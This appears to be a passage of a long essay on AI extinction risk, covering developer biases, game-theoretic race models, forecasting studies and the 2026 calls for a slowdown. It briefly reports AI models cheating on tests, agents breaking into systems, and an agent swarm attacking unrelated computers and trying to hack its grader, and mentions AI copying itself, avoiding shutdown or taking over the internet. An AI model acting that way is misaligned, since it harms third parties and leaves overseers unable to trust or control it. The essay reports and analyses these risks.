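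Money may also influence what AI developers believe. Staff at AI companies often hold shares that would lose much of their value if development stopped, and people tend to overlook facts that would lose them a lot of money. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected many colleagues to feel the same. Zeteo reasonably asks whether they would still do it after Anthropic sells its shares to the public. The survey evidence for a financial bias is thin. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but only about 14 respondents worked in industry. In the much larger London survey, the share of researchers most worried about existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia.

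An organisation can also lose sight of a danger gradually, without anyone being especially biased. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber seals protecting the joints in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept a certain amount of it as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the unusually cold morning of *Challenger*'s launch, a seal failed completely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that some engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000.

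The conditions for the same drift exist at AI companies. Models cheat on tests and agents break into systems they should leave alone, but so far nobody has died as a result, so the next such incident will seem a little more ordinary. But OpenAI suspended some internal work with Astra when it could no longer rule out a critical hacking ability, and an organisation deep in this kind of drift would probably have found a reason to carry on. The gap between NASA's engineers and its managers is the more troubling parallel. Hubinger, Wang and Nanda resemble the engineers more than the managers, and the people who approve a release may have a very different estimate of the risk.

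### Why a builder might overrate it

Worried people choose to work on safety, so the specialists who know the arguments best were also the most likely to accept them from the start. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median among general AI researchers in 2023. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the discussion began, though the organisers had added a qualification to the question. Neither group is a fair sample of informed opinion, and those who spend most of their time with people like these may come to see 25% as moderate.

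Incentives can also push risk estimates upwards. A safety team needs a danger to justify its budget, and a company that describes its product as a threat to humanity is also advertising how powerful it is. Coxon and Thomas both denied that the warnings were marketing, and Coxon's denial is easier to believe because he had just given up his job. News outlets also favour alarming views, because a researcher who resigns in fear makes a better story than one who stays and thinks the risk is 1%.

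So the existence of bias isn't evidence for either side. Because of the selection effects, a safety specialist's estimate of 50% shouldn't be taken as the view of the whole field. The sceptics' confidence should be treated with similar caution, because people who make a technology easily become confident that they can control it.

### Which failure of foresight is common now

Few of the people who matter most are still completely unaware of the concern that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of several leading companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and their staff now argue about it in public. Complete unawareness may still exist in the wider profession, where a third of respondents to Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem, and in smaller companies that adapt other people's models.

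Dismissing the risk is more common, though probably less common than it used to be. LeCun is the clearest example, and the 42% of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about held a milder version of this view. The distance of AGI is a considerably weaker reason not to worry now than it was when they responded.

At the companies closest to building a dangerous system, the likelier failures are misjudgement and disregard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 10–25% and Elon Musk's at 10–30%, and both men run companies that train leading models. Those estimates are for AI in general, and neither man is likely to think that his company's next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If one of those models could kill everyone, its developer would most probably have misjudged it, much as the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged their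 bomb. But someone who keeps building stronger systems while giving the whole enterprise a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe has foreseen the danger, and is disregarding it unless going ahead makes catastrophe less likely than stopping would.

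## What developers who know the risk have reason to do

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of how a developer would decide whether to build a dangerous system. The models show which beliefs and interests would have to change before a developer who already knows the danger had a reason to stop, but they can't show how real companies decide.

### One developer acting alone

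Suppose that only one developer can build a certain system. Success would bring it a benefit B, and the death of everyone would cost it a loss L. If p is the chance that everyone dies, and not building brings neither gain nor loss, building is worthwhile when

(1 − p)B > pL

Rearranging gives p < B/(B + L). The right side is the developer's threshold, the highest chance of extinction it would accept. If the people in charge think their own deaths would be nine times as bad as success would be good, then L = 9B and the threshold is 10%. If they also count the deaths of everyone else, L might be 999B, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

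The numbers are only illustrations, but two developers with different thresholds can agree that a system has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and one will build it while the other refuses. For the same reason, a warning may change nothing. A developer who had never thought of extinction, and now gives it a 5% chance, would still build the system if its threshold were 10%. It would stop if a test raised its estimate to 15%. A developer with a threshold of 0.1% would usually stop once it realised that extinction was a serious possibility.

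A government that cared equally about all its citizens would have a threshold too, and the economist Jones (2023) calculated what it might be in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain. If extra income keeps enough of its value as people get richer, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once, but nobody knows how to measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

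Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking, which depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people grow richer.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the threshold so much because they are the same kind of good that extinction destroys, whereas a rich person gains little from becoming richer. Jones notes that many people think a risk of everyone dying together is worse than each person separately facing the same risk of death, and that taking this view into account would lower all these figures.

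Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a far higher number by considering only the life expectancy of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 more years if a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

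That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and it leaves out future generations. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. So even someone who accepts Bostrom's values and the 97% figure could have good reason not to launch this year. The social threshold isn't always lower than a company's private one, and it depends heavily on whose lives count and what the alternative to launching is.

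*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Safety research can even increase it. For example, a developer willing to accept a risk of up to 10% would not release a system with a 15% risk. If a new technique cut the risk to 8%, the developer would release the system, and the world's risk from it would rise from zero to 8%.

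### A rival who would build it anyway

Now add a rival who will build the same kind of system with probability q if the developer holds back. The rival's system is equally dangerous. If it turns out well, the developer still gets a smaller benefit b from it, perhaps through better medicines. Assume also that only one of them ever builds, so the rival gives up if the developer goes ahead. Building is then worth (1 − p)B − pL to the developer, and holding back is worth q[(1 − p)b − pL]. Building is the better choice when

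(1 − p)(B − qb) > pL(1 − q)

The table shows how the threshold changes if L = 9B and b = B/2.

| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Highest risk the developer would accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 100% | Anything short of certain extinction |

If the rival is 90% likely to build, holding back removes only a tenth of the danger, and the developer gives up more than half of its expected benefit by doing so. But the threshold rises only because the developer would gain less from the rival's success than from its own. If b = B, the threshold stays at 10% for any q below 100%. "Someone else would build it anyway" is therefore an excuse for taking a larger risk only if the developer also wants to be the one who succeeds.

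*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies an extreme case in which a developer's rival is already racing and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Both die if either one's system fails, so the catastrophe counts equally against racing and holding back, and making it worse deters neither developer. Tan calls the range of conditions in which developers rationally deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and expects that even a smaller disaster would not scare them out of deploying.

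The result depends on each developer assuming that the other will race regardless. If q is 90% instead of 100%, raising the loss from 9B to 999B cuts the threshold from 38% to about 0.5%, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal again. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of coming first. To deter players who are already racing, Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and requiring the winner to share the prize, which would raise b towards B.

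A developer's estimate of q deserves at least as much scrutiny as its estimate of p. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in developing superintelligence because it would happen even without him. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. Those six months have no value in the rival model, although safety researchers could use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke it to start.

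One physicist who knew the danger of his discovery probably overestimated a rival. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

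Developers may also believe that they are safer than their rivals. If the rival's system has a chance p′ of killing everyone, building first lowers the overall risk only when p < qp′. For example, if a developer's own system carries a 10% risk and the rival is 90% likely to build, the rival's system must carry a risk above 11%. If the rival is only 50% likely to build, that risk must exceed 20%. This is a reasonable argument for going ahead, but not every company can be safer than its rivals.

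The assumption that only one system gets built is also doubtful, since several companies already sell similar models. If the rival will build regardless and each system has an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, building both creates a 19% risk of extinction. Holding back would reduce that risk to 10%.

### Cutting safety work to get ahead

In both models so far, a developer can only build or not build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets developers choose how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

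A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

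| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, but with five teams, competition still makes disaster more likely than not. When all the teams can see each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If it took more precautions, the team behind would have reason to cut its own and overtake.

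Reducing enmity lowers the danger, and with two teams, halving e cuts the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. The effects of information and the number of teams are less consistent. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

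A team that saw no danger would have no reason to take precautions, since they would only slow it down, and in this model taking no precautions makes disaster certain. Developers are therefore not better off ignorant of the danger, even though information about progress does harm in the model.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also doesn't let teams decline to build or revise their safety levels, as real companies can. The 2026 calls for a slowdown prompted Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background. While the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk grows with the gap.

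Among the simple strategies studied, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. At middling risk, both racing and pacing are stable. At high risk, constant racing is no longer stable but pacing is, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety research. The firms pace themselves even though they care only about profit and ignore everyone else's losses. But both firms have to know how large the risk is, because they would race if they wrongly thought it was low.

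Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can't see a firm's unreleased models for a while, because the firm can build a lead before anyone responds. The 2013 model gives a different result because its teams can't respond to each other over time, so seeing a close rival only gives the leader a reason to cut safety. Real companies adjust their plans constantly, which makes the newer model a better guide to whether they should reveal their progress. It is less realistic in assuming that safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do.

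*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states instead of companies, and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. In the 2013 model, a team with maximum enmity considers the two equally bad. If the states think a catastrophe is bad enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If they think it somewhat less bad, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. In each case, the outcome depends on how bad the states believe a catastrophe would be, so a change of belief could end the race even if the technology stayed the same.

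### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

People often compare the AI race to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Conitzer tested this comparison on the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In the model, each of two players gains 1 by starting it and nothing if only the other player does. Starting it also causes expected damage r to both players.

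If the damage adds up when both start, each gets 1 − 2r. At r = 3/4, a player who starts alone gets 1/4 and the other gets −3/4. If both start, each gets −1/2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if neither had started, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game changes with r, and also if a second attempt adds no danger. This could happen if self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody yet knows which.

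| Expected damage r | If the damage adds up | If a second attempt adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both may start or neither may |

The bottom-right case is a Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate, but each has reason to cooperate only if they expect the other to. Conitzer compares it to two candle-loving tenants who share a house that might be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well too, since that won't change whether the house burns. But two sensible people would agree to do without candles. Conitzer suspects that they could end up lighting them only out of habit, after years in which the candles were too small to matter, and that AI companies may be in a similar position.

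With L = 9B, as in the threshold model, r is roughly ten times the chance of extinction. If the damage adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when that chance is between about 5% and 10%. Below this range both players gain by going ahead, and above it neither has a reason to start. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma simply because one thinks the chance of extinction is 7% and the other thinks 15%.

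The players may also disagree about r. Suppose an optimist thinks it is 1/4 and a worried player thinks it is 3/2. If each attempt adds damage, the worried player holds back while the optimist goes ahead. If a second attempt adds no damage, the worried player joins in, expecting −1/2 from doing so and −3/2 from holding back. A single optimist can then draw in a developer who believes that neither of them should go ahead.

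Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risk well enough to assign a value to r. At an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because some people imagined a stronger version of today's AI, some imagined AI that runs its own factories, and some imagined AI whose reasoning humans could not follow at all. The model also assumes that a developer presses a button at a definite moment, whereas companies automate their research gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could create such a moment by agreeing on a clear red line.

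### Why one mistaken developer is enough

Even developers who want only what is best for everyone can take too much risk. Suppose five of them each consider the same dangerous step, such as releasing a system with a certain ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. To keep the chance at 10% with five developers, each could be wrong only about 2% of the time.

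When any one member of a group can act for everybody, the most optimistic member decides, and that member's estimate of the benefits is usually too high even if the group's average estimate is accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but only Thomas Austin needed to think it a good idea. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

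The 41% figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But AI companies use similar methods, run many of the same tests and read the same research, so one hidden flaw could mislead them all. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests another reason people might make the same mistake. Many people now consult the same few AI models before making a judgement, so they could reach the same wrong answer if the models share errors and people adopt those errors. AI developers probably rely on such advice more than most people do.

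When developers' mistakes are correlated, it is less likely that only one of them will underestimate the risk and more likely that all of them will. The table compares three cases in which each developer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance that a flaw misleads all five developers, and their other errors are independent.

| The developers' mistakes | At least one of the five goes ahead | A majority of the five approves |
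|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

A majority vote, one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest, works extremely well against independent mistakes but does not correct shared ones. To catch a shared mistake, the group would need someone who tests systems differently.

Bostrom and colleagues also recommend that the developers pool their evidence, though companies may refuse to share it, or may still disagree after doing so. Each developer could instead demand more evidence before acting, because if it is the only one that wants to go ahead, it is probably wrong. In their example, a single decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefits, while each of four should act only if its estimate is above zero by about the size of a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the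 curse is not inherent in collective action, since people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously. But to do this they must recognise their situation and care about the common good. A company that expects to profit from going first has less reason to correct for its own optimism.

Developers could instead defer to a law, an institution or a vote, as biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference. If only organisations able to build superintelligence could vote, the result would be biased towards going ahead, because the vote would exclude everyone who decided long ago that it was too dangerous and never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues also mention participants who want a vote but intend to proceed whatever its result.

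*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Dissidents and whistleblowers have done a lot of good by ignoring their peers. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that encouraging it was useful. The objection is strong when mistakes can be corrected, because society can keep the ideas that work and drop the others, but it does little to justify releasing a system that nobody could stop.

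The same arithmetic can prevent developers from stopping. If a pause needs the consent of all five, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting a good proposal, the proposal fails 41% of the time. A majority rule would avoid this, but would need some way to bind the minority.

### When knowing the danger changes the outcome

In all these models, a developer that learns of the danger makes extinction less likely if the news moves its estimate past its threshold and its decision affects what happens. Learning of the danger can also help a developer that never considers stopping. For example, two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.0, with each able to see the other's capability. A team unaware of the danger takes no precautions.

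| Who knows of the danger | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 100% | 100% |
| Only the leading team | 50% | 50% |
| Both teams | 0% | 50% |

Telling the leading team about the risk halves the danger, because that team can then use its lead to take precautions. If it gave up more than its lead, the other team would win without taking any precautions. Telling the other team as well removes the remaining danger if that team would accept losing to a safe rival, but achieves nothing if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. These results come from a very simple model, but they suggest that warning only the most careful developer leaves much of the danger in place.

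Awareness also doesn't change what a developer does if its estimate of the risk was already above its threshold or remains below it. It also doesn't help if the developer is sure that a rival will build an equally dangerous system. The developer may be wrong about this, and acting on that belief gives its rivals a reason to believe the same.

Knowing about the danger can even increase it, because a system powerful enough to end humanity is probably powerful enough to be very valuable. Jones observes that the futures in which AI greatly improves living standards seem the most likely to carry an existential risk. Suppose a developer with B = 1 and L = 9 has shelved a system because it puts the risk at 12%, above its threshold of 10%. It then discovers that the system is much more powerful than it thought. Its estimate of the risk rises to 15%, but the benefit B triples to 3, which raises the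 threshold to 3/12, or 25%. The developer now has a reason to build the system, even though it considers the system more dangerous than before.

A warning can have the same effect by changing what developers expect of each other. If a warning persuades a developer that a rival is 90% likely to go ahead, rather than 50%, the highest risk the developer would accept rises from 14% to 38%. A believable promise by the rival to hold back would lower that limit again, even if nobody learned anything new about the system.

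## What warnings to developers have done so far

In the decision models, a warning makes extinction less likely only if it changes what developers believe and then what they do. To test whether beliefs change, researchers have asked people who disagree about AI to argue with each other, and recorded their estimates before and after. The actions of people who were worried are documented, but interpretations of them differ widely.

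### Whether arguments change estimates

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Those who worried most about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

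The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at the project's funder and by the effective altruism community, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

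Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also largely agreed about technology, and both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

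One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's results thought that an argument which fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting ability is probably not a good one. The superforecasters' record on AI weakens this point. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, against 24.6% for the experts. They had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. But these results give little support to the concerned side either, because across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

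Newcomers are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under another name, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then answered questions for about 50. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

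| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Ten self-described experts are also too few to show that experts become less worried. Still, most developers at the leading companies now resemble the people in the bottom rows of the table more than those in the top row. Field's reading test, which is closer to an experiment on AI researchers, found no clear effect either.

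An informal poll of Americans suggests that people's response to an argument depends heavily on whether counterarguments accompany it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that reading one argument for AI risk raised people's estimates of the risk by about 1.3% on average. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments below the argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The poll also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to making music, which people found about as compelling as the real ones. I wouldn't expect developers to be that easily confused, but they do hear every argument along with its rebuttals.

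Estimates of the risk seem to respond more to what AI does than to arguments. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but expected to change their minds if an evaluator such as METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, one of the best test questions the two groups could devise was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period this century at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. So an expert who came to expect rapid progress would become far more worried without hearing any new argument about danger.

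### People who feared AI and then built it

Some of the people who took the warnings most seriously started AI companies. Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, met Legg and Hassabis through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

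OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Elon Musk to say that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, Musk v. OpenAI.

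In another email from the case, sent in September 2017, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that they had started the company partly to stop Hassabis from creating a dictatorship with AI. Sutskever therefore thought it would be a bad idea to give Musk enough control to create one himself.

Dario Amodei was also concerned about the danger before he worked in technology. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated MIRI's strategy for dealing with it. By 2017 Amodei was on OpenAI's two-person safety team, and he told a podcast that he hoped the organisations joining the field could be made to cooperate.

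He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to work on the problem. According to the *New Yorker*'s April 2026 account, which Alexander quotes, Hedley showed OpenAI's executives how a coalition of AI companies, working with an international body like NATO, might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley was recalling, nine years later, a dispute among people who had since fallen out. Amodei and several colleagues left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic.

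### Whether the warnings sped up the race

In 2023 Altman wrote on social media that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about a critic, but the history supports much of the claim. People who are warned that AI could be powerful also learn that it could be valuable, and some will pursue it for that reason.

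In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that precautions are practical and gets its rivals to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He writes that the method works best for a company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

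Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He believes that even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate. If so, spreading them does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. Amodei also concedes that a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

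The usual defence of companies founded out of worry about AI is that somebody else would have built these systems with less care. Google had the money, the staff and, from 2017, the network design behind today's language models. Anthropic's experience also seems to support the defence. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, and OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. But OpenAI itself existed because its founders were afraid of Google, so worry about AI had helped to create the company that made Anthropic's restraint useless. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI would have moved if neither company had existed.

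Even if someone would have built the same systems eventually, the delay could matter. In an invented example, careful founders build a dangerous system in 2030 with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Without them, a careless company would have built it in 2034. That company's risk would have been 25% in 2030, but safety research lowers it every year. If it falls by 3 points a year, it would have been 13% by 2034, and the careful founders raised the risk slightly. If it falls by only 1 point a year, it would have been 21%, and they reduced the risk.

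Nobody knows the real rate, and it has probably changed over time. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, losing those early years did little harm. But he runs a company that used those years to get ahead, and neither he nor the people who think the time would have been valuable can go back and test their view.

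### The calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

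Amodei went further on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader assessing them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

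His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

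Altman and Musk responded favourably to the call, and Hassabis also backed it. The heads of four rival companies therefore agreed on the hardest question in the race models. Their support required little of them, though, because the steps that would slow anyone down depended on governments.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

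### Hype, regulatory capture and the Cold War

Critics have suggested several reasons why companies would describe their own products as dangerous. The warnings might advertise how powerful the products are, or distract people from current harms. They might also lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest firms from competitors.

Alexander answers that independent researchers are just as worried, and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. The 2013 conversation is good evidence for the second point, because Amodei would not have a product to promote for another eight years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an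 obvious interest in deciding how fast everyone may develop AI.

The details of the November proposal count somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. But Anthropic could afford mandatory audits more easily than a small competitor could, so these details don't fully answer the charge.

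China's complaint that the September campaign was a Cold War tactic has some basis, since Amodei's essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and his plan combines talks with China with continued limits on its access to technology. It is difficult to ask a rival to slow down while trying to keep it behind. TechRadar reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. John Strand, who owns a security company, had suspected that the calls for a slowdown were purely performative, but after hearing from both governments he decided that it almost didn't matter whether they were.

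### What had changed by December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no binding rules, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering some. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed building more data centres that day.

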